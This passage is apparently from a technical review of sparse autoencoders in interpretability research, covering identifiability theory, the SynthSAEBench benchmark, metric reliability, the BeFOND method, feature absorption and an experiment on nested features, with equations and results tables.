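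To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They compared four methods: a standard sparse autoencoder, one with extra layers in the encoder, one that kept its learned dictionary but searched for each code, and sparse coding throughout.

When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, extra layers raised the MCC by about 0.1. When only the true dictionary was supplied, searching for each code gave the best result. With both the codes and the dictionary unknown, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods on the codes and about 10% higher than the standard autoencoder on the dictionary. So a weak encoder can also lead to a worse dictionary, presumably because the two train together. Sparse coding kept its lead across nearly all the tested combinations of $N$ and $M$, with three or nine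 active features.

Part of the sparse coding method's lead may come from its ability to use negative values. The feature values came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative, but a ReLU latent cannot be negative. The advantage of extra encoder layers is better evidence, because that network presumably couldn't output negative values either. That advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time.

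Unequal frequencies made the task harder, as they had for bars. When some features were much more common and stronger than others, scores when nothing was known in advance fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Better inference also didn't always give more interpretable latents. On the language model GPT-2, an encoder with an extra layer scored 0.83 in an automated test of explanations, compared with about 0.6 for a standard encoder, but iterative sparse coding did no better than the standard encoder. O'Neill and colleagues thought they had probably trained the sparse coding model poorly.

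### Guarantees for very sparse features

The other theoretical question is whether training finds the right dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls identifiability "a stubborn issue" for sparse autoencoders. Classical guarantees for dictionary learning require low coherence, which means that the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. If they overlap heavily, different sparse combinations can produce the same activation. More recently, researchers have tried to specify what sparse autoencoders need to recover the right dictionary, but all of their results assume that features add up, so they could apply only to additive bars.

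Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that all features are independent and equally likely to be active. Their autoencoder has no bias and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If no two true directions have a positive dot product, then as features become extremely sparse, using the true directions as the weights is optimal and recovers every feature. With as many latents as features, it is the only optimal solution. The true directions work because, at this sparsity, almost every non-empty input contains only one feature, so no other feature interferes with it.

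At ordinary sparsity the same weights can still be optimal for some geometries, but the activations don't match the feature strengths. In one example from Cui and colleagues, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, but the latent activations are 0.2 and 0. They call this feature shrinking. In a second example, the three directions at 120 degrees have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the latent activations are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two features vanish.

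These examples combine two different problems. In the first, the input contains only the difference of 0.2 between the opposite features, and strengths of 0.2 and 0 reconstruct it perfectly. No method could recover the original values from that input alone. In the second, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would also reconstruct the input exactly, so a search could have kept one of the two features that vanished. That part of the error is an amortisation gap. (An L1 penalty causes yet another kind of shrinking. As a reader of the Conjecture report pointed out, a latent that must represent the number 2 under the loss $(2-x)^2+|x|$ will settle at 1.5.)

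In simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser. They also proposed weighting the reconstruction error towards input dimensions with high variance, which brought the latents closer to the true values when sparsity was low. They conclude that full recovery is impossible at realistic sparsity. This conclusion holds for the encoder they analyse, but their examples don't rule out better results from a different encoder.

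Standard bars are independent and equally common, as the theorem requires, but they fall far short of the extreme sparsity it also requires, since most 8 by 8 images contain two or more bars. If bars were rare enough to satisfy the theorem, almost every non-blank image would contain only one, as in Rumelhart and Zipser's easier task.

Bars also violate the condition on directions, because a row and a column share a pixel and so have a cosine of 1/8. Subtracting each image's average brightness fixes this. The cosine is then −1/7 between two rows and 0 between a row and a column. An encoder with these directions would output 1 for a row when no other row is present, 6/7 when one other is, and 5/7 when two others are. It would detect every bar correctly unless all eight rows or all eight columns were present. So although extreme sparsity is enough for recovery, some sets of features need much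 less of it.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar limit for a wider family of methods. If each of $n$ features is active with probability at most $p\le 1/n$, the training loss is approximated by the sum of the losses on each feature alone, with an error of at most $n^2Cp^2$, where $C$ is the largest possible squared error on one input. The paper does not explicitly assume independence, but the bound seems to need something close to it, because two features that always occur together never appear alone, and a sum over single features would miss them. For 8 by 8 bars, $p$ is twice the allowed $1/n$ and the bound is $4C$, too large to be informative.

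Even in this limit, a low loss doesn't guarantee recovery. Without a sparsity penalty, the approximate loss is zero whenever the network reconstructs each feature direction. Tang and colleagues show an example with a loss near zero in which no latent matches any of the four true features. Training can also get stuck before it recovers the features. In their smallest case, one latent responds to both features and the other is dead, and small changes to the encoder or the decoder alone don't reduce the loss.

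### Guarantees that limit co-occurrence

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, replace independence with a limit on how often features occur together. Their conditions for identifiability are:

- Each data point contains at most a fixed number of features.
- When a feature is present, its average strength isn't negligible.
- For any two features, the share of the first one's appearances that also contain the second is far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features.
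- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

Any other dictionary that satisfies these conditions and fits the same data contains either the same features, up to small errors, or split versions of them. The number of features need not be known in advance.

Independent features can break the third condition if they are common. With a million features, the limit is 0.1%, so a feature that appears in 1% of inputs exceeds it. A language model feature such as "this text is in English" would probably exceed it by a wide margin.

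On the 8 by 8 grid, a given second bar is present in 1/8 of a bar's appearances, which is below the limit of $1/\sqrt{16}=1/4$ but not far below it. Larger grids do better. If images contain two bars on average, both the co-occurrence and the cosine between rows and columns fall as the inverse of the grid's width, while the limit falls only as the inverse of its square root. Additive bars on a large grid would therefore come close to meeting all four conditions, provided the experimenter caps the number of bars per image.

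The co-occurrence limit seems to matter in practice too. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders on 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit is 1/16. The share of recovered features dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached this limit.

Chen and colleagues' training method adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active at a target rate, much as Földiák's earlier network for the bars problem adjusted its thresholds. They proved that a simplified version of the method recovers all the features with high probability. The target must exceed the feature's frequency $f$ but stay below roughly $\sqrt f$, or below $f$ times the number of dimensions if that is smaller. In simulations with rare and common features, giving groups of latents different targets helped the network learn some of the rare ones.

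The training theorem doesn't cover bars, because it assumes that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors. It also requires an unrealistic number of latents. For 384 features, a target rate of 1% and three equally strong features per input, the formula gives 384 million. The corresponding experiments used at most three latents per feature. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between latents, which the theorem ignores. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so training pushes the other latents toward it less. Lateral inhibition had a similar effect in Földiák's network.

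*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) requires even less separation between features, only that for any two, each sometimes occurs without the other. Under this condition, a near-optimal dictionary that is too small for all the features still recovers those that are common enough relative to the total frequency of the features that don't fit.

But their theorem requires features with graded strengths. Inputs that contain features 1 and 2 at varying strengths fill part of a plane, and inputs that contain 1 and 3 fill part of another. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, and the proof uses such intersections to isolate single features. On-off bars don't meet this requirement, because each combination of bars produces a single point. The theorem also assumes that every input has the same number of active features, so the features can't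 be strictly independent. The bars with random strengths that Velychko and colleagues used are closer to these conditions than Földiák's, though the number of bars still varies between inputs and their strengths can be negative.

### What an optimal dictionary must look like

A different approach is to make no assumptions about how the data arose and ask which features an optimal dictionary could contain. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, does this for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and the best possible code for each input, so there is no amortisation gap. For two latents with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, whose decoder vectors are at an angle $\theta$, one condition is that

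$$-\cos\theta$$

must lie between the smallest and largest values that $(z_2-\mu_2)/\mu_2$ takes while $z_1=0$, where $\mu_2$ is the mean of $z_2$ and its minimum is zero. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

For independent bars with a probability of 1/8, this quantity is −1 when the second bar is absent and 7 when it is present. Both values occur when the first bar is absent, so the condition holds at every angle. If two features always occur together, the only value when the first is absent is −1, so the condition holds only if their directions are identical. The autoencoder therefore merges them, as expected from the two-feature example at the start. Nested features such as "dog" and "labrador" fail for the same reason, since inputs without dogs contain no labradors.

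The condition depends on the range of values, not on full independence, so correlated features can satisfy it if each still takes its extreme values while the other is off. Standard bars easily satisfy the condition, but satisfying it doesn't guarantee recovery. Dorrell also tested a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 and found no violations among some 3,700 latents on text like its training data, but found some on French text and code. This suggests that trained autoencoders obey the condition, but it doesn't show that their latents are causes.

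Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries is less encouraging. With unlimited width, the L1 penalty is lowest when every combination of bars has its own latent, which on the 8 by 8 grid means up to roughly 65,500 latents. For example, when a row and a column appear together, two latents with decoder vectors of length 1 need a total activation of $2\sqrt8\approx5.66$ to reconstruct them, while a single latent for the cross needs only $\sqrt{18}\approx4.24$. Földiák designed his network to avoid this kind of code. Limiting the number of latents prevents it, but a user who widens the dictionary to catch every feature also allows latents for combinations, and neither the MMCS nor the MCC would reveal them.

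## SynthSAEBench and its 16,384 known features

Most of these experiments used at most a few hundred features, and each group of researchers made its own data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a shared test with 16,384 features. It is the closest current counterpart of the bars problem, because the experimenter knows every cause and when it is active, and anyone can train on the same data. Unlike the bars, the features are neither independent nor equally common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted data that resembled a language model's activations but still let them check every latent.

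### How the data are made

Each data point is a vector of 768 numbers,

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,d_i+b,$$

where $d_i$ is a fixed random direction of length 1, $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $b$ is a small constant vector. About 34 features are active at a time and all other strengths are zero. The contributions simply add up, so there is no equivalent of two bars crossing.

To decide which features are on, the generator draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a normal distribution. It switches the feature on if

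$$g_i>\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the matching cut-off on the bell curve. For a probability of 10% the cut-off is 1.28. The numbers $g_i$ are correlated with one another, so some features tend to fire together, but each still fires at its own rate.

These correlations come from 25 shared random factors and are weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction. They matter more for rare features. Two independent features that each fire in 1% of inputs would fire together once in 10,000 inputs, and a correlation of 0.05 raises that to about 1.4 times.

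The feature probabilities range from 40% down to 0.05%, a factor of 800. In Spratling's hardest bars test, the common bars were only four times as frequent as the rare ones.

A much stronger dependence comes from a hierarchy. It contains 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Three rules apply within a tree:

- A child can be on only if its parent is on, as a dog must also be an animal.
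- Siblings exclude one another. If several would fire, the generator keeps one at random.
- The generator multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average.

The first two rules make child features fire less often, so the generator raises their initial probabilities to compensate. For example, if a child should fire in 2% of inputs and its parent fires in 10%, the child starts with a probability of 20%, plus a correction for its siblings.

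The hierarchy makes the true features redundant in Barlow's sense, so they are not a factorial code. If a parent fires in 10% of inputs and each of its four children in 2%, the five separate entropies add to 1.03 bits, but the joint entropy is only 0.70 bits.

With 21 features per dimension, the directions must overlap. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

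The overlaps add up to superposition noise. An activation has an average length of 28, so its dot product with an unrelated direction is typically around $28/\sqrt{768}\approx1$. A feature that is present usually adds another 4 or 5 to the dot product with its own direction. A filter with a threshold should therefore detect most features, much as one could detect row 3 on the 5 by 5 grid.

### What full recovery means with 4,096 latents

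Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder trained on it has latents. They measure recovery with the MCC, averaged over the 4,096 matched pairs. This score measures only whether each latent is clean, so an autoencoder can score a perfect 1 even though 12,288 features have no latent.

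Common features contribute most to reconstruction, so one would expect the latents to represent roughly the 4,096 most common ones. These all belong to the hierarchy, because the generator gives the highest probabilities to features in the trees, starting with the roots.

A clean dictionary may not even give the lowest reconstruction error. Suppose a parent has a latent but its four children don't, and each child is on for 20% of the parent's appearances. If all the strengths are 1, the directions are perpendicular and the latent always fires at the same strength, the best decoder vector points along the average of these inputs,

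$$d_{\text{parent}}+0.2\,(d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4).$$

Its cosine with the parent's direction is 0.93. Harpur's network learned similar mixtures when it had fewer units than bars. An MCC below 1 can therefore mean that training successfully minimised an error that mixtures reduce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this, and think new methods should make a narrow autoencoder recover features cleanly.

### Better recovery with worse reconstruction

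To measure detection, they match each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder vector and compare when the two are active. Precision is the share of the latent's activations for which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances for which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

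Plain accuracy would be useless for rare features, because a latent that never fires is 99.9% accurate for a feature present in 0.1% of inputs.

The comparison covers five kinds of autoencoder, with an average of 15 to 45 active latents. The standard kind uses an L1 penalty. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each batch of examples, so the average number of active latents is fixed, but individual examples can have more or fewer.

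A Matryoshka autoencoder is named after the Russian nesting dolls. The version tested here uses BatchTopK, but it must also reconstruct the input from smaller parts of its dictionary:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\{128,\,512,\,2048,\,4096\}}\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. (Training adds a term to revive inactive latents.) The first 128 latents have to do a reasonable job by themselves, which encourages them to represent common, general features and makes it costly to leave those features to more specific latents.

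The fifth kind, matching pursuit, has no separate encoder. It selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with the unexplained part of the input, then subtracting that latent's contribution.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best recovery and the best F1 (peaking at about 0.88) but reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but did poorly on recovery and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in between and similar to each other. As on the 5 by 5 bars, reconstruction error was a poor measure of whether single units represented single causes.

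With more active latents, recall rose and precision fell, and no setting gave an F1 near 1. Logistic regression did much better, with an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison isn't fair, because logistic regression was trained on the true labels and its threshold could be tuned for each feature. But a logistic regression probe computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, as a JumpReLU latent does. One-pass encoders can therefore *detect* these features almost perfectly, even though O'Neill and colleagues proved that they can't recover all strengths exactly. Most of the gap between the two methods must come from learning without labels.

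Part of the Matryoshka autoencoder's advantage may come from how its dictionary was divided. The first three parts have 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, exactly the numbers of features on the first three levels of the hierarchy. Someone working with a language model wouldn't know these numbers. But the match can't explain the whole advantage, because Matryoshka autoencoders still had the best recovery and F1 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a deeper hierarchy with two children per parent.

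They also varied how much a feature's strength changes between inputs. Greater variation improved recovery of the directions, which fits the earlier evidence that graded strengths help separate causes. But it lowered F1, because weak activations are hard to distinguish from superposition noise. When strengths varied most, the plain L1 autoencoder had the best recovery.

### How matching pursuit exploits overlap

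Matching pursuit can correct errors that a single pass cannot. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, a single pass measured two active features at half strength. Matching pursuit first records 0.5 for feature 1 and subtracts that contribution from the input. It then finds 0.75 for feature 2, subtracts that too, and adds 0.375 to feature 1. As these steps repeat, both totals approach the correct strength of 1.

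The same procedure can also reduce the error by using features that are absent. After it has removed the main features, the remainder will still overlap by chance with some of the 4,096 decoder vectors. If those vectors and the remainder were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.13 in 768 dimensions and 0.22 in 256. Subtracting the best match would remove about 1.6% of the remaining squared error in 768 dimensions and 4.8% in 256, so a wrong latent reduces the error more when there are fewer dimensions.

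Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, explained variance fell for the other autoencoders but rose for matching pursuit, even as matching pursuit's recovery and F1 declined. They conclude that matching pursuit fits superposition noise, and suggest that this may be why simple encoders are hard to beat in practice.

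Later results make that suggestion less convincing. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, ran a similar comparison with slightly different data and settings. When the number of dimensions dropped from 768 to 256, matching pursuit's MCC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, while Matryoshka's fell from 0.76 to 0.51. Matching pursuit may well fit noise, but at high overlap it recovered far more of the dictionary than the simple encoders did.

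### Testing the tests used on language models

Researchers can also use the known features to check the measures they rely on when they have no ground truth. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes many of these measures in a suite of eight metrics, which it applies to more than 200 autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight metrics despite weaker reconstruction, the same pattern as on the artificial data.

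In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested three of these metrics on SynthSAEBench:

- **Sparse probing** selects the few latents most informative about a labelled concept and trains a classifier on them. Higher accuracy is better.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained to recognise professions from texts in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
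- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents that matter most for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the others.

Chanin replaced the concepts with known features. One probing task was to tell whether feature 1,347 was on. Others used combinations of two or three features, since a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. He trained 35 autoencoders, seven of each kind, whose MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He also built an oracle with 4,096 true directions and their exact activations, and three degraded controls. Two had random weights, and the third was a trained autoencoder with its decoder vectors shuffled among the latents.

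A good metric should rank the trained autoencoders in roughly the same order as the MCC does. The rank correlations were as follows, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

| Metric | Number of latents used | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
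| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth reasonably well, but TPP scores did not at the usual setting of 10 latents. SCR scores tracked it at 10 latents, but at 500 they tended to be lower for better autoencoders. Even at 10, the perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on SCR. One likely reason is that a clean code represents the unwanted attribute with only a few latents, so switching off a fixed number also removes unrelated ones.

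Sparse probing also leaves little room to distinguish good autoencoders from better ones, because with 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy. It never uses the decoder, so when Chanin shuffled the decoder of an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, the score only went from 0.858 to 0.857. An automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can describe what activates a latent, stayed at 0.790. Both scores would therefore be nearly the same if every latent had the wrong direction. SCR and TPP are unreliable, but they did reveal this error by falling to almost zero.

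The RAVEL metric also detected it, with its score falling from 0.697 to 0.290. RAVEL changes the latents for one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. Chanin couldn't compare RAVEL with ground truth because it needs a real language model.

Chanin also tested on Gemma-2-2B whether metrics improve during training and give consistent results when repeated. TPP scores with 50 or more latents got worse as training went on, and with 10 latents the score varied by 39% between repeated evaluations of one autoencoder. A version of sparse probing with 113 tasks instead of five was the most reliable metric overall. Reconstruction error separated different autoencoders even more clearly, but on the artificial data it favours the wrong method, ranking matching pursuit ahead of Matryoshka.

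The table depends on treating the MCC as the truth, but F1 sometimes gives a different ranking. For most kinds of autoencoder, F1 falls as more latents become active, while the MCC holds steady or rises slightly. The correlations also depend on the data. In smaller tests on three variants of the benchmark, the correlation between SCR and the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so much of that range could be chance, but these results give little reason to trust SCR on a language model.

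### Lateral inhibition again

In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues reported the best results in their comparison on the benchmark, with a method that resembles Földiák's network. Their method, BeFOND, treats each latent as on or off and keeps a probability $r_i$ that it is on. Instead of an encoder, it repeatedly updates these probabilities. If the noise has unit variance, the rule is

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=w_i\cdot x-\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,r_j-\tfrac12\lVert w_i\rVert^2-\beta\,(u_i-u_{i,0}),\qquad r_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i}},$$

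where $w_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, $u_{i,0}$ reflects how often it is on in general, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that expectation counts. The terms play much the same parts as in Földiák's equation, but the inhibition follows from the overlap between decoder vectors, not from how often units fire together. Latents with opposed vectors can also excite each other.

An example from Vafaii and colleagues shows why the interaction helps. Rain wets both the lawn and the roof, while a sprinkler wets only the lawn. If the lawn is wet and the roof reading is ambiguous, the exact probability that the sprinkler was on is 29%. If the roof is clearly wet, rain explains the wet lawn, and the probability drops to 3%. BeFOND gives 23% and 2%, while the best encoder that uses one weighted sum per latent gives 14% and 6%.

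BeFOND also trains the dictionary with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than how much it changes the weights. With ordinary gradient descent, the average update for a feature is proportional to how often it is active, so a feature 800 times rarer than another learns about 800 times more slowly. The natural gradient cancels this effect. The proof of this holds the inferred activations fixed and assumes that their statistics match the model's expectations, so it describes real training only approximately.

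Vafaii and colleagues trained autoencoders with the recommended 4,096 latents and also with one latent for every feature. At the larger width, they averaged F1 over all 16,384 features. The last column gives single runs with retuned sparsity and extra steps to prevent or revive inactive latents:

| Method | MCC, 4,096 latents | MCC, 16,384 latents | F1, 16,384 latents | MCC, 16,384 latents, modified training |
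|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | – |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.78 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | – |

BeFOND's F1 was 0.95 even on the rarest quarter of features. This is strong evidence that a method can learn most of these features without labels, including rare ones that usually occur with a parent.

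The comparison suits BeFOND in one respect. Vafaii and colleagues turned off the rule that scales a child's strength with its parent's, so a feature usually had nearly the same strength whenever it was on. This is close to BeFOND's assumption that features are either on or off, and the method might lose some of its lead on the standard data. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK in a test on Gemma-2-2B.

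### Does failure here predict failure on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because its data satisfy the assumption, built into sparse autoencoders, that features are linear directions. They argue that a method that fails on these data is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be false.

This argument works only if the benchmark is easier than a language model in every way that matters, but the benchmark may be harder in some ways. SynthSAEBench calculates that even with ten trillion random directions in a model with at least 6,000 dimensions, each direction's largest overlap with another would average below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. A method that fails on the benchmark because of overlap might therefore do better on a large model. The paper also says that the number of features in a language model is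 unknown, as is the strength of their correlations and hierarchies.

A poor score can also come from the training recipe. About 5,200 of the Matryoshka autoencoder's 16,384 latents never fired, and its MCC was 0.58. The modified recipe raised the MCC to 0.84 on the same artificial data, so the lower score was not a limit of Matryoshka autoencoders.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their claim by noting that the benchmark reproduces several findings from language models, including the strengths of Matryoshka and the weaknesses of matching pursuit. But these findings were known before they designed the benchmark, and their case would be more convincing if it predicted results that nobody had yet seen. Chanin is also an author of SAEBench, the audit and the BeFOND paper, so most of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

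BeFOND provides a small test of whether success on artificial data carries over to a real language model, and in its case it did. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK, and it led by at least 1.5 percentage points in probing with a single latent. But Vafaii and colleagues also tested another iterative method with a different learning rule. With 16,384 latents on the artificial data, that method had an MCC of 0.78, far above BatchTopK's 0.54 before the modified training. On Gemma-2-2B, it did worse than BatchTopK on both RAVEL, where it scored 0.685, and single-latent probing.

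Success on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of success on a language model, which is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument. Failure is more informative when it persists across widths, amounts of overlap and training recipes, because it is then less likely to result from one arbitrary choice. Even then, it can't show what limits autoencoders on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis", but their data satisfy that hypothesis by design. The experiment shows that autoencoders can fail when features are linear, but it doesn't measure how much more they lose when some features are not.

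## A recovery test with nested features

SynthSAEBench combines a hierarchy with overlapping directions and unequal frequencies, so it is hard to tell how much the hierarchy alone harms recovery. A calculation with two features isolates this effect.

### Why nesting rewards the wrong dictionary

Let A and B be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that B is active only when A is, just as every labrador is a dog. If both have strength 1 when active, the possible nonzero inputs are A and A + B. Latents for A and B reconstruct both inputs perfectly. But as with two features that always occur together, pointing B's latent midway between A and B lowers the L1 penalty on A + B from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41. Reconstruction is still perfect, because the new latent represents A + B by itself and A's latent still represents A alone.

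This works only because B never occurs alone. If it did, the midway latent would leave at least half of B's squared length unexplained, because cancelling the unwanted A component would require a negative activation. With a loss of half the squared error plus 0.01 times the sum of the activations, the midway latent lowers the average loss only if B appears with A more than about 40 times as often as without it. On Földiák's 8 by 8 grid, a given bar appears without another given bar seven times as often as with it. A method that makes this mistake on nested features could therefore pass the standard bars test every time. A bars test could catch the mistake if, for example, column 2 appeared only when row 3 did.

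### Absorption in a language model

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption. The latent for a general feature goes silent when a more specific feature is present, because the specific latent has taken over its direction. Their derivation moves gradually from the correct dictionary to the absorbing one. With $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the encoder vectors $e$ and decoder vectors $d$ are

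$$e_A=A-\delta B,\quad d_A=A,\qquad e_B=B,\quad d_B=B+\delta A.$$

On the input A + B, the two latents have activations of $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)A+(B+\delta A)=A+B$ for any $\delta$, but the activations add up to $2-\delta$. The penalty is therefore lowest at $\delta=1$, where the latent for A is inactive. The derivation overstates the reduction in the penalty because the length of $d_B$ grows to √2. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

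Chanin and colleagues then trained a small autoencoder on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features was still active in 5% of inputs but only alongside the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction. The autoencoder recovered the other two features as well as before.

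Absorption also occurred when the nesting was imperfect. When the rarer feature appeared alone 5% of the time, the common feature's latent still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, absorbed a nested feature too. It can activate only a limited number of latents, so representing two features with one latent lets it activate another.

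Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B by having it name the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. In a public autoencoder for one of the model's early layers, one latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier used for S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. This damage disappeared when the researchers first removed the classifier's direction from the decoder vector.

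They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some trained on two other language models. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35% and point out that these rates depend on directions learned from labels, not on the model's own units. If Gemma has no general feature for S that is active on "short", the latent's inactivity on that word might not be a mistake. We would need data with known features to tell.

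Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied a related kind of merging on such data. Their child features all contain a shared parent direction, plus a part of their own with length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are active and each latent in use costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $\lambda k$. A single latent for the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when

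$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

Trained TopK autoencoders, which use a fixed number of latents per input, switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for the children's own parts. So training can lead to the merging that the objective favors, at least when a few features point in perpendicular directions.

### The O43 experiment

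With many overlapping features, it is harder to predict what training will find. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) notes that classical theory guarantees a unique dictionary when codes are sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Features in real networks occur together too often for that guarantee to apply. One of the survey's open problems is to determine when every dictionary that minimises the L1 loss recovers the true directions, and when it merges features that occur together. Open problem O43 in Levine's wider research agenda, MAIS ("Math for AI Safety"), is an experiment on what training actually does.

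Plascencia reported the first results in September 2026, in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is on with probability 1/32, at a strength between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the second feature, the child, can be on only if the first one is. The nesting fraction is the share of pairs that are nested. When it is 0, all 256 features are independent and an average of eight are on at once.

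The problem defines three outcomes in advance:

- **Recovery:** every one of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95.
- **Merge:** the decoder vector of an active latent lies within 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features. Both weights are at least 0.1, and its cosine with each feature is at most 0.9.
- **Split:** at least two active latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same feature.

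Under these definitions, some latents count as neither a merge nor a recovery. Because strengths vary, a latent midway between parent and child is no longer free of errors. It adds too much of the parent whenever the child is stronger. If the parent A and the child B are perpendicular, a latent can tilt from B only as far as B + ½A without ever making this error. That direction has a cosine of 0.894 with B, so it only just counts as a merge, and a slightly smaller tilt would count as neither.

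The full experiment combines 11 nesting fractions, five penalties and three dictionary sizes into 165 settings, with 20 random starts each. Every training step uses all 262,144 examples, and 20 fits with 256 latents took about ten hours, so Plascencia ran only ten settings, or 200 fits. None of these fits recovered the dictionary or merged any features.

| Nesting fraction | Penalty λ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of 0.90 or more | Code density relative to truth |
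|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 15× |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.0 | 17× |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 13× |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 12× |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 13× |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 19× |
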